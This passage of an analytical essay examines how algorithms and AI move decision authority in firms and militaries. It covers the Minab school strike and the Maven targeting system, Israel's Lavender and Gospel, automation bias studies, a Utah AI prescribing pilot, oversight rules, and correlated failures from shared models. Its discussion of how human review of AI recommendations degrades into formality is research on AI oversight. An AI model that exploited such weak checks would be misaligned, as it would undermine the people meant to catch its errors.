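But the inspectors were only half as likely to visit the algorithms' choices as their own. Suppose that an inspector's choices average 10 violations, an algorithm's average 15, and the list has equal numbers of each. An inspector who visits the algorithm's choices half as often as their own would find an average of 11.7 violations per visit, which is only a third of the possible gain.

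The inspectors seem to have ignored the recommendations because they preferred their own rules of thumb about which restaurants were dirty. Glaeser and colleagues found little sign that ignoring them led to shorter trips, more serious violations found or more visits to overdue restaurants. Dislike of algorithms is also an unlikely explanation, since the department had not told the inspectors where the recommendations came from.

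The department let inspectors keep the right to choose, and others did the same. Glaeser and colleagues interviewed 29 inspection departments, all of which gave inspectors considerable freedom over what to inspect first. The published version of the study, *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2024), extends the interviews to 55 departments. An organization can therefore have an algorithm that predicts better than its staff and still leave the decision to them.

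The car-parts retailer described in FM magazine made a different choice. Its software recommends which of nearly half a million parts each store should carry, and a handful of managers can override it for thousands of stores. In one product category, they overrode it in about 48 percent of decisions. The researchers judged that an override was probably a mistake in 38 percent of all decisions in the category, or roughly four in five overrides. Because a few people exercise this discretion for the whole chain, the example shows that a company can keep people in charge of its algorithm and still be highly centralized.

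The overrides were more valuable when a part was new or demand for it was volatile, because the software had less relevant history to learn from. Some people are also much better at overriding than others. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a study of American bail decisions by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, found that 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that the other 10 percent were both more accurate and fairer than the algorithm.

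These results give headquarters a reason to limit overrides but not to ban them. It could reserve them for unfamiliar cases or for people with a good record. It could also ask local staff to correct the algorithm's inputs instead of its recommendations, as in the spare-parts experiment where merchants' adjustments raised profits. In each case, headquarters would give up some decisions but control who may depart from the algorithm and when.

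### Cutting a layer of managers

Companies that introduce AI may also cut middle managers, but this does not show whether they have centralized. If a retailer dismisses its regional managers, their decisions could move up to the operations director, which would centralize control, or down to the stores, which would decentralize it.

| | Decisions that go to the director | Decisions that go to store managers | Decisions that go to head office's software |
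|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| Company B | 3 | 17 | 0 |
| Company C | 2 | 3 | 15 |

All three companies now have the same organization chart, with one director above 100 store managers, but Company A has mostly centralized decisions and Company B has mostly delegated them. In Company C, the director personally decides very little, but whoever sets the software's rules controls most of what happens in the stores.

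Company A's arrangement may also not work as intended. A director with 100 stores has a tenth as much time for each as a regional manager had, and could become the overloaded superior that Aghion and Tirole describe. AI could prevent this by summarizing the store managers' proposals and flagging the doubtful ones, but the director would then depend on those summaries.

The factory studies found both centralization and decentralization. In the plants Labro and colleagues studied, spending on managers fell and authority moved up. Bloom and colleagues found that plant managers had more autonomy in firms with ERP. These firms were also more likely to have several plants, a rough sign that headquarters oversaw more managers. Where CAD/CAM was used, workers likewise had more autonomy, and more people reported directly to each plant manager.

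The cuts may also be a response to competition rather than technology. Bloom and colleagues note that other economists see competition as the cause of an earlier trend toward fewer layers of management. A company that cuts managers soon after buying AI may be responding to a cheaper rival.

The factory data end in 2015, before generative AI. Predictive analytics favored headquarters partly because numbers are easy to send and compare. Generative AI can make text easier to compare too, so headquarters could compare 100 store managers' weekly reports without having regional managers read them. It could also answer store managers' questions directly, which would reduce the number of problems they pass up to their bosses, as in Garicano's theory.

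A global survey that FM magazine reported in August 2026 gives some support to the second possibility. Employees who used AI regularly felt more self-sufficient, but AI was also replacing informal conversations through which people learn from one another. Employees can feel self-sufficient without having more authority. If junior staff lose the conversations in which they learn the business, they may also become less able to judge the AI's output.

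In Xu and colleagues' model, spans of control narrow before they widen, which suggests that companies should be careful about cutting managers early. A company that dismisses its managers as soon as it buys the software assumes that the AI is already good enough.

A company could measure how generative AI affects authority by introducing it gradually, as the 15 firms did with the hiring test, and counting how many questions staff escalated to managers before and after. If it also planned to remove a layer of managers, it would need to do so at a different time to tell which change had affected who made decisions.

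### What carries over to armed forces

The distinction between information and communication should also apply to armies. The studies of overrides are relevant too, since officers, like inspectors and hiring managers, may overestimate how well their rules of thumb work. But applying the companies' results directly to war would be a mistake.

Labro and colleagues found that predictive analytics was most common in stable industries, where past data predict the future better. An enemy, unlike most customers, has a reason to defeat predictions. If an army's software learns to recognize supply trucks by their routes, the enemy can change the routes or send empty trucks along the old ones. War is therefore more like the car-parts retailer's new products and volatile demand than its ordinary stock, and an officer's override may be more useful than the average override in a company.

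Bloom and colleagues found that plant managers had more autonomy where data lines were expensive, so an army that expects poor communications should also delegate more. But jamming can cut a unit's link without warning, whereas the plant managers faced the same cost every day and could learn to work without headquarters. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig add that drones in combat may need to respond within milliseconds, which would leave no time to ask headquarters even over a working link.

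The stakes change what counts as a good override. Suppose a program recommends 100 strikes, of which 95 would hit legitimate targets and 5 would kill families. An officer stops 20 of them, including 4 of the 5 mistakes. The officer was wrong in 16 of 20 overrides, about the same rate as the car-parts managers, and reduced the number of correct decisions from 95 to 83. Whether the overrides were worthwhile depends on how the army weighs 16 missed targets against four families spared. The army may also never learn which strikes were mistakes, whereas a retailer can check which parts sold.

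Tying careers more closely to measured performance could be especially dangerous in an army, because officers in war often report their own results, whereas sensors and sales records supply many of a factory's measurements. Pressure to perform well can lead officers to distort their reports. A Ukrainian commander's superior, for example, delayed reporting a lost position to avoid looking worse than the next sector. More accurate targets would not help if headquarters judged officers by false reports.

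Companies also face competitors who may find a better way to divide decisions. *The Power of Prediction* (2021), a survey of more than 30,000 American manufacturing plants, found that plants using predictive analytics had up to $918,000 more in sales than competitors that used similar inputs without it. Owners who see such a difference have a reason to change how they run the company. Competition is an imperfect test, as the Mrs. Fields case shows, but armies in peacetime lack it. Exercises can reveal some mistakes if the opposing side is free to jam the network and mislead the software. Otherwise an army may discover that it has centralized the wrong decisions only when it is losing, as Iraq's did in the 1980s.

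## Where human oversight of AI decisions actually takes place

Human oversight is a person's ability to understand, check, change or stop what an AI system does or recommends. Before a target reaches a military commander, other people have made most of the choices that determine whether the strike will be a mistake. Armed forces nevertheless often describe oversight as a single act, the commander's approval of the strike.

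### From database to weapon

In a hypothetical example, an army plans to strike a building that it believes is an ammunition depot. Years earlier, an analyst entered the building's coordinates in a target database and labeled it a depot. Officials later bought software to search the database and compare it with new images. Someone set a confidence threshold, the score above which the software flags a building, and someone decided how many civilian deaths the army would accept. Once war begins, a targeting team nominates the building, reviewers check the file, a commander approves the strike and a crew fires.

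| Point | Who usually controls it | What they can change | What limits them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the database | Intelligence analysts | Whether the building is listed as a depot | Thousands of entries, little urgency in peacetime |
| Choosing the model | Procurement officials and the vendor | Which kinds of error are likely | They cannot foresee particular strikes |
| Setting thresholds | Senior commanders and lawyers | How much doubt and civilian harm to accept | They decide for many cases at once |
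| Nominating | Targeting staff | Whether the building joins the list | Pressure to supply targets |
| Reviewing | Analysts and lawyers | Whether it stays on the list | Hours or minutes per file, often the same records |
| Approving | Commander | Whether and when to strike | A short summary, many other targets |
| Firing | Crew | Whether to abort | Sometimes only a set of coordinates |

The commander has the most formal authority over this strike but often knows less about the building than anyone who handled its file. The crew carrying out a strike can sometimes see something that headquarters missed. At Uruzgan, for example, the helicopter crews stopped firing when they saw brightly colored clothing that nobody at headquarters had noticed. A crew that launches a cruise missile from a distant ship cannot see the target.

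The software's threshold can matter more than the human review that follows. Suppose, with invented figures, that the software puts forward 200 buildings at a threshold of 90 percent, 10 of them civilian, and 500 at a threshold of 70 percent, 75 of them civilian. If reviewers catch half of the errors, they miss 5 civilian buildings at the stricter threshold and about 38 at the looser one. To miss only 5 at the looser threshold, they would have to catch 93 percent of the errors while reading two and a half times as many files.

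### The Minab school strike

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in the south of the country. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) put the time at around 10:45 in the morning. Families were racing back to the school to fetch their children, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*

The school had once been part of a neighboring base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and American records still listed it as a military site. Yuan (2026), citing CNN in a Chinese-language report for the news agency Xinhua, writes that satellite images show the school and the base sharing one compound in 2013. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. An image from December 2025 shows people apparently playing in the yard.

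*The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that one American analyst flagged changes at a building in 2019, using a digital tool that had no link to the official target database. Others reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected its entry. The main database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people typing in updates. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule.

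Both systems marked information on Iranian targets as needing an update before use. Three people told CNN that senior commanders bypassed those warnings, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). In Yuan's summary, Pentagon leaders were pressing subordinates to supply targets quickly. Analysts at U.S. Central Command, the headquarters for American operations in the Middle East, therefore updated the most threatening targets first, such as missile launchers and aircraft. Many lower-priority entries stayed unchanged. By various accounts, the information on the school was seven to ten years old.

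A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in September that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). This is compatible with the American sources' account that the target was the base. If the records listed the school as one of the base's buildings, someone could have aimed at it precisely without knowing it was a school. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack.

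The reported death tolls differ considerably. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) gives both the local prosecutor's count and the UN mission's, and *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (CNN, 2026) gives the highest figure.

| Who counted | Deaths | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Minab's prosecutor | 156 | 120 |
| UN fact-finding mission | 157 | 123 |
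| Iranian state media, as AP reports it | 168 | Most |
| Iran's ambassador to the UN | At least 175 | Most |
| Iranian state media, as CNN reports it | 182 | 168 |

AP gives 168 as the total, while CNN gives it as the number of children, so one of them may have misread the same announcement. A figure near 156 is the most credible because the prosecutor and the mission arrived at almost the same total and give breakdowns of the dead.

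President Trump said on March 7 that Iran had done it. ProPublica notes that he gave no evidence, and that the next day the research group Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk missile striking next to the school. Only the United States is known to have Tomahawks in this war. According to Shalev, Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, testified on May 19 that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile.

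The investigation has moved slowly. Two damage assessments, finished within a week, indicated that the United States was responsible. An independent inquiry then interviewed those involved and sent its findings to Central Command in April. But CNN's sources said that nobody had ordered the usual third assessment, in which the Defense Intelligence Agency examines all the relevant intelligence. A U.S. official replied that the inquiry was meant to replace it. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the document had been nearly finished for months and would not be released until after the November 3 elections. The Pentagon had still not released it by November 26,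 when *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reviewed the case.

### What AI had to do with it

American forces used the Maven Smart System to plan the campaign, and some reports say that Claude, the Anthropic language model built into Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. That doesn't mean AI chose the school. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) reports that the base would have been a "deliberate" target, from a list that people had compiled over decades. In his account, the military used AI mainly to find unknown or moving targets, and Claude mainly to scan and summarize documents.

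Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) quotes that judgment but also describes a preliminary military assessment that the school ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Klare calls AI's role unclear. Both accounts could be right, since software can rank and schedule an entry that a person wrote years earlier.

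Crootof's *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026) compares Minab with American strikes on an Afghan medical facility in 2015, which killed at least 42 people, and on misidentified civilians in Kabul in 2021. Such errors predate the use of AI for targeting at this scale. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues, however, that AI can amplify a failure it did not create.

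The amplification argument is partly persuasive, because a command that can plan only 200 strikes in a day will probably choose the most important targets, which its analysts are also most likely to have checked. If it can plan 1,000, it gets further down the list, to entries like the one for Minab. But the supply of missiles and aircraft also limits how many targets a command can hit, and staff may have drawn up the opening strikes weeks earlier. The investigation could settle much of this by showing whether the school was on the first-day list before anyone used Maven to build or rank that list.

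AI might also have prevented the strike. A scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school, according to a Reuters report cited by Albergotti, and software can run that search for every target on a list. Since the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the system. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, drawing on Bloomberg, reports that Maven can now flag inconsistencies in the intelligence and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Maven still cannot correct the authoritative database, so an analyst who gets such a flag has to get the entry changed outside Maven.

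### Which check could have caught the error

| Check | Level | What reportedly happened |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst's note of 2019 | Individual analyst | Never reached the target database |
| Correcting the database entry | Intelligence staff | Several reviews, no correction |
| Warning that information was out of date | Senior commanders | Commanders bypassed it |
| Vetting of the intelligence behind a target | Central Command | Optional, and unclear whether it took place |
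| Last review, 24 to 48 hours before a strike | Human reviewers | Unclear whether anyone asked for a comparison of old and new images |
| Launch | Missile crew | Little chance of seeing the building |

The analyst knew that the site had changed but had no authority over the target list, and the senior commanders who had that authority did not, as far as anyone has reported, know about the school. The warnings they bypassed were about the age of the information on many targets, and old entries are usually still correct. The American military neither got the analyst's knowledge to the commanders nor gave the analyst a say in the decision, which are Jensen and Meckling's two solutions.

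The last reviewers were unlikely to fix this because, as Albergotti explains, someone with only the outdated file had little reason to doubt that the area was military. They could have asked for computer vision software to compare the images, but normally did so only after noticing an anomaly. More time to reread the same file would not have helped much.

A simpler remedy would have been to give the analyst the right to suspend an entry until someone had looked at it again. If analysts suspended 50 of 1,000 targets and 45 turned out to be military, the command would lose some time on those 45 but avoid five potentially disastrous strikes. Commanders would still approve every strike, but they would need a current file before approving strikes on the suspended targets.

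Checks after a strike can protect the next target. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards, whoever or whatever made the decision. According to CNN's sources, Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the inquiry's interviews had revealed, while other commanders were still launching strikes on Iran. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* adds a possible motive for not ordering the third assessment. After the war of June 2025, a similar assessment had contradicted the president's claims about Iran's nuclear program, and the director of the agency that produced it lost his job.

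### The arithmetic of attention

If one commander had approved all thousand targets within the 24 hours, one at a time and without sleeping, he could have spent at most 86 seconds on each, on average. The White House later counted more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 342 a day, or one about every four minutes around the clock.

These figures don't measure how long anyone spent, because several commanders can share the approvals and can approve planned targets days ahead. A better estimate starts with the work a useful check requires. If an analyst needs two hours to compare old and new images of a site, search public listings and write up the result, a thousand targets take 2,000 hours. The command needs 84 analysts if all the checks happen in the last 48 hours and each analyst works 24 of them, but nine if the checks begin four weeks earlier and each analyst works 60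 hours a week.

The true workload would have been larger, because a command must also check targets that it ends up not striking. If it checked ten candidates for every target struck, doing the work over four weeks would take 84 analysts. That is still feasible for a military with thousands of people gathering intelligence and building target lists. Minab got too little attention partly because the command had so much to check so late.

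Analysts had good reason to check the missile launchers first, since these could kill American troops. But if a target was too unimportant to check before the first day of the war, the strike on it could presumably have waited until the second. The best argument for striking it on the first day is that the enemy may empty a base once the war begins. Steven Feldstein, a former U.S. official, suggested another reason to O'Connor, which was that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military success. If headquarters measures success by the number of targets struck, its staff have little incentive to delay a strike.

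### Gospel and Lavender

Reporting on Israel's campaign in Gaza describes in more detail what reviewers do under this kind of pressure. The Israeli military has used a system called the Gospel to recommend buildings and other structures as targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the general staff, said in 2023 that the military's target-producing software could generate 100 targets in Gaza in a day, up from about 50 per year previously.

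Yuval Abraham's *Lavender* (2024), a +972 Magazine investigation based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that the army's Lavender system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The army had approved the system for wide use after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding it right about 90 percent of the time. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

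At 20 seconds each, one officer could review all 37,000 names in 206 hours, or about 17 twelve-hour shifts. If a tenth of the names were wrong, 3,700 people did not belong on the list. Checking that the target was male would catch a woman using a militant's phone, but it could not distinguish a fighter from a male relative or a police officer. Commanders therefore knew from the sample roughly how many mistakes to expect, but the later review could not find most of them.

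Commanders had also decided in advance how much civilian harm was acceptable. Abraham's sources said that early in the war the army would accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant. The New York Times' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters* (2024) reported that an order of October 7, 2023, let mid-ranking officers approve strikes endangering up to 20 civilians. The high command therefore set the limit for thousands of strikes while lower-ranking officers gained the right to approve them, a change that would look like decentralization if judged only by the approvers' ranks.

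The Israeli military disputes much of this. It told The Guardian in April 2024 that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack. It said it did not use AI to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone was one, and that its rules required analysts to verify every target independently. In 2023 it had described the Gospel's aim as a complete match between the machine's recommendation and a person's identification. A complete match would be as hard to interpret as a low override rate in a company.

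The disagreement is partly about words, since a database that combines sources can also be used to score people, and partly about practice. The rules may well have required an independent examination that some officers cut to 20 seconds, but the accounts of six anonymous officers are not enough to establish how common that was. The system's logs could help establish it if they record how long each reviewer had a file open and how many targets reviewers rejected.

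### How much people defer to machines

The strongest evidence on automation bias comes from outside war. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists classified breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
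|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 45% |

Experience helped, but even the best group was wrong more often than right after a bad suggestion. The radiologists were trained and were looking directly at the evidence, so a commander who sees only a summary would probably find it harder to spot an error. However, the radiologists knew that no patient's treatment depended on their answers, which may have made them less careful.

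In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. People who knew least about AI were slightly reluctant to follow its advice. Those who knew a little trusted it too much, and the effect leveled off among those who knew more. Brief training could therefore make officers defer too much if it familiarizes them with the software without showing them how it fails. The participants were members of the public, so trained officers may behave differently.

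Military accidents have involved errors by both automated systems and the people using them. In 2003, American Patriot air defense batteries shot down a British and an American jet after misidentifying them as missiles, and crews who had learned to trust the system did not stop them. In 1988, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly recorded the airliner as climbing, but the Navy's investigation found that crew members had told the captain it was descending. O'Connor describes the case as a mistake made by overwhelmed people without any AI.

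The restaurant inspectors and hiring managers in the company studies did the opposite of the radiologists and rejected advice that was better than their own judgment. They had time to form their own view, and preferred it. A reviewer with 86 seconds and no other source of information has nothing to compare the recommendation with, which is why Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House warned, in a comment Klare quotes, that approval could become "a mere formality."

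### From every case to a sample

An organization with too many cases to review individually can review a sample. A pilot in Utah does this in planned stages. Since October 5, 2026, an AI system from Nolla Health has issued new acne prescriptions there without a doctor's visit, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026). The system can prescribe only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin.

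| Patients | What the physician does | What the physician can still change |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription | The prescription, before the patient gets it |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews decisions afterwards | The rest of the treatment |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample | Treatment in the sampled cases, and the system itself |

The physician gradually shifts from overseeing individual prescriptions to overseeing the system that issues them. Suppose the system eventually issues 1,000 prescriptions a week, 1 percent of them harmful, and the physician checks 50. The week's sample has about a 39 percent chance of including at least one of the ten harmful prescriptions. Over four weeks, that chance rises to 87 percent. Sampling will therefore probably reveal the problem within a month or so, but by then no physician will have looked at the cases of most of the 40 patients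 affected.

For acne creams that may be a sensible trade-off, because the harm is usually mild, patients can report it, and a physician can change the treatment. But the first 100 cases can't rule out rare problems. If 1 percent of prescriptions were harmful, there would still be a 37 percent chance of finding none among the first 100.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 software developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. So more output per person does not necessarily mean worse output, even when people have less time to review each piece.

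The share of changes a firm reverses can stay the same while the number of errors grows. If a firm reverses 2 percent of its changes, doubling them from 1,000 to 2,000 raises the reversals from 20 to 40. Reversals also include only the mistakes that somebody finds. Programmers find many mistakes quickly because the program crashes or a customer complains, and they can usually restore the old version. An army cannot reverse a strike, and it may never learn of a mistake unless someone investigates. Checking a random sample of targets before a strike could still help. A team that rechecked 50 random entries from the Iranian target list in January 2026 might have missed the school, but it could have estimated how many entries were out of date.

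### What the rules require

The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." It does not require a person to approve each shot. Before development and again before use, senior officials must review most weapons that can select and attack targets by themselves. All systems need realistic testing.

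The directive barely covers a case like Minab because it governs weapon systems, whereas Maven recommends targets and people choose them. A Tomahawk that flies to coordinates someone has approved does not select its own target. The older duty in the law of war to take all feasible precautions fits better. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence shows a failure to meet that duty. The duty extends to the people who maintain the database, although what was feasible in the rush before a war is open to argument.

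Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret and override their output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias. For some uses of remote biometric identification, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The second check may add nothing if both people rely on the same record.

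The EU AI Act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, so its human oversight requirement, Article 14, does not cover military targeting systems, for which it would be a demanding standard. The requirement is not yet in force for civilian systems either, because an amendment this year postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

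| | Directive 3000.09 | Article 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | American weapon systems with autonomous functions | High-risk civilian AI in the EU |
| Main requirement | Appropriate human judgment over the use of force | People able to understand, override and stop the system |
| Automation bias | No specific duty on target reviewers | Overseers must be able to stay aware of it |
| Decision support such as Maven | Mostly outside its scope | Excluded when the use is exclusively military |

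Neither sets a minimum time for reviewing a case or a maximum age for the data behind it. An army could easily write both limits into its own procedures, and software could enforce them by blocking any target whose file has expired. A commander could still waive the limit, but only by name and for a particular target.

### The vendor's share of control

The company that supplies a model also influences what the model will do, through training, safeguards, updates and contract terms. A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic has made that influence a legal question. The Next Web reports in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026) that the dispute began when Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated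 Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Klare reports that the Pentagon barred the company from serving the military and recruited other suppliers, including OpenAI.

The courts have split. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation 2–1. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

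The government's concern is reasonable, because a commander needs to know that a tool will work in the middle of a campaign, and no voter chose the supplier. But a supplier may know better than its customer where a model is unreliable, and a contract condition is one of the few checks that a commander under time pressure cannot waive alone. Still, the condition would have had limited reach, because it concerned weapons that act without human approval, and people approved the strike on Minab.

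Anthropic's removal also shows that a vendor can have little control when the customer has alternatives, since the Pentagon kept Maven after losing Anthropic as a supplier. Lower-level units cannot switch suppliers, and a targeting officer whose list changes overnight may not know whether the enemy has moved or someone has updated the software.

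## Whether centralization makes failures happen together

Several people can check a decision and all miss the same error, as happened with the outdated record behind the Minab strike. This is a correlated failure: errors tend to occur together because units share a model, a data source, a network or a decision-maker. Centralization seems likely to cause more of these failures, because a mistake at headquarters affects every unit at once, but local commanders who all rely on the same software can also fail together.

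### The same average, worse bad days

Suppose an army has 100 units, and each makes a serious error on 5 percent of days. The average is five errors a day, whether or not the errors are related. Correlation affects how far a particular day can stray from that average. If *n* units each err with probability *p*, and the errors of any two units have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the number of errors is

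*np*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

The first part, *np*(1 − *p*), is the variance when units err independently. The last bracket accounts for the tendency of each unit's errors to coincide with those of the other 99. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, gives the typical distance from the average.

| Correlation between units | Average errors per day | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
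| 0 | 5 | 2.2 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 5.3 |
| 0.3 | 5 | 12.1 |
| 1 | 5 | 21.8 |

For example, the correlation is about 0.3 if two units err on 94 days out of 100 and 52 units err on each of the other six. If the army has enough reserves to rescue ten units a day, it is overwhelmed on those six days. If the errors were independent, more than ten units would err on only about one day in 100.

Correlated failures harm the army because it can absorb a few failures but not many at once. A retailer that loses the same amount on every bad stock order, and can afford an occasional terrible week, would lose the same total over the years whether the bad orders happened together or separately.

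### Two reviewers with one model

Organizations often add a second reviewer to catch the first one's mistakes. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) models how the arrangement of reviewers affects which mistakes get through. In a "hierarchy," a project goes ahead only if two bureaus approve it in turn. In a "polyarchy," two firms judge projects separately, and a project goes ahead if either accepts it.

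Suppose each reviewer wrongly approves 20 percent of bad proposals and rightly approves 80 percent of good ones. If they judge independently, requiring both to approve lets through 4 percent of the bad proposals (0.2 × 0.2) but only 64 percent of the good ones. Letting either approve lets through 36 percent of the bad and 96 percent of the good. With these figures, the two arrangements do equally well if good and bad proposals are equally common and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Requiring both approvals is better for an army that considers bombing a school much worse than missing a depot.

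The benefit of a second approval depends on the reviewers making different mistakes.

| Correlation between the reviewers' mistakes | Bad proposals approved if both must agree | Bad proposals approved if either can approve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 36% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 28% |
| 1, because both follow the same model | 20% | 20% |

In the last row, the arrangement makes no difference. If an army requires two signatures but lets both officers follow the same software, its error rate is the same as with one review.

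### Sharing a model without sharing a commander

The same reasoning applies to decisions made at different levels. Suppose 100 units must each decide whether to use a certain type of road, and the wrong answer leads them into a minefield. Each source of information is wrong 5 percent of the time.

| Who decides | What they rely on | Average units lost per day | Days on which all 100 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
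| Each commander | Separate scouts | 5 | Practically none |
| Each commander | The same model | 5 | 5% |
| Headquarters, for everyone | The same model | 5 | 5% |
| Headquarters, for everyone | Majority of three independent sources | 0.7 | 0.7% |

Delegating the decision gives no protection in the second row, because every commander gets the same wrong answer. In the last row, all 100 units still fail when headquarters is wrong, but this happens much less often. Headquarters could avoid these joint failures by judging each road separately on different evidence. Correlation between failures therefore depends on what the units share, and a single decision-maker is only one possibility.

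An organization with a single decision-maker depends more on who holds that job. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems*, find that the quality of managers varies more over time in a centralized system, because the leader's ability affects appointments throughout the organization, for better or worse. A central AI model could have a similar effect, since the quality of each version would affect decisions everywhere it is used.

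### Algorithmic monoculture

When many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, researchers call it algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with a crop that a single disease can wipe out. The usual worry is that an unexpected shock will make the algorithm fail for everyone. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that monoculture can also make decisions worse without a shock, even if the algorithm is more accurate than the people it replaces.

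In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own evaluator or a vendor's algorithm, which gives every firm the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate still available. If both use the algorithm, the firm that chooses second has to take the algorithm's second choice. If it had its own ranking, its first choice might still be available. Under the theorem's conditions, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice in either ranking is better on average than the second.

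The example below uses the Mallows model, a standard ranking model that Kleinberg and Raghavan discuss, to rank three candidates worth $200,000, $100,000 and nothing to a firm. A firm's own evaluator ranks the best candidate first 57 percent of the time, and the algorithm does so 60 percent of the time. The table gives the average value of the person the firm hires.

| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
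|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | $124,100 | $122,900 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | $127,700 | $123,600 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it, but both then do slightly worse than if neither had. Two artillery batteries choosing targets from one ranked list are in a similar position, because the second battery to choose has to take the second-ranked target.

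The loss in this example is only about half a percent, and a sufficiently accurate algorithm would remove it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper bound on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem is therefore better evidence that an algorithm's accuracy for one user can be misleading than that shared algorithms do serious harm.

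### How often different models make the same mistakes

Buying models from several companies helps an organization avoid monoculture only if the models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

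Random picking is a low baseline for agreement on wrong answers, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time, often because it was attractive. People might choose it too. Even so, a second model that chooses the same wrong answer can't catch the first one's error.

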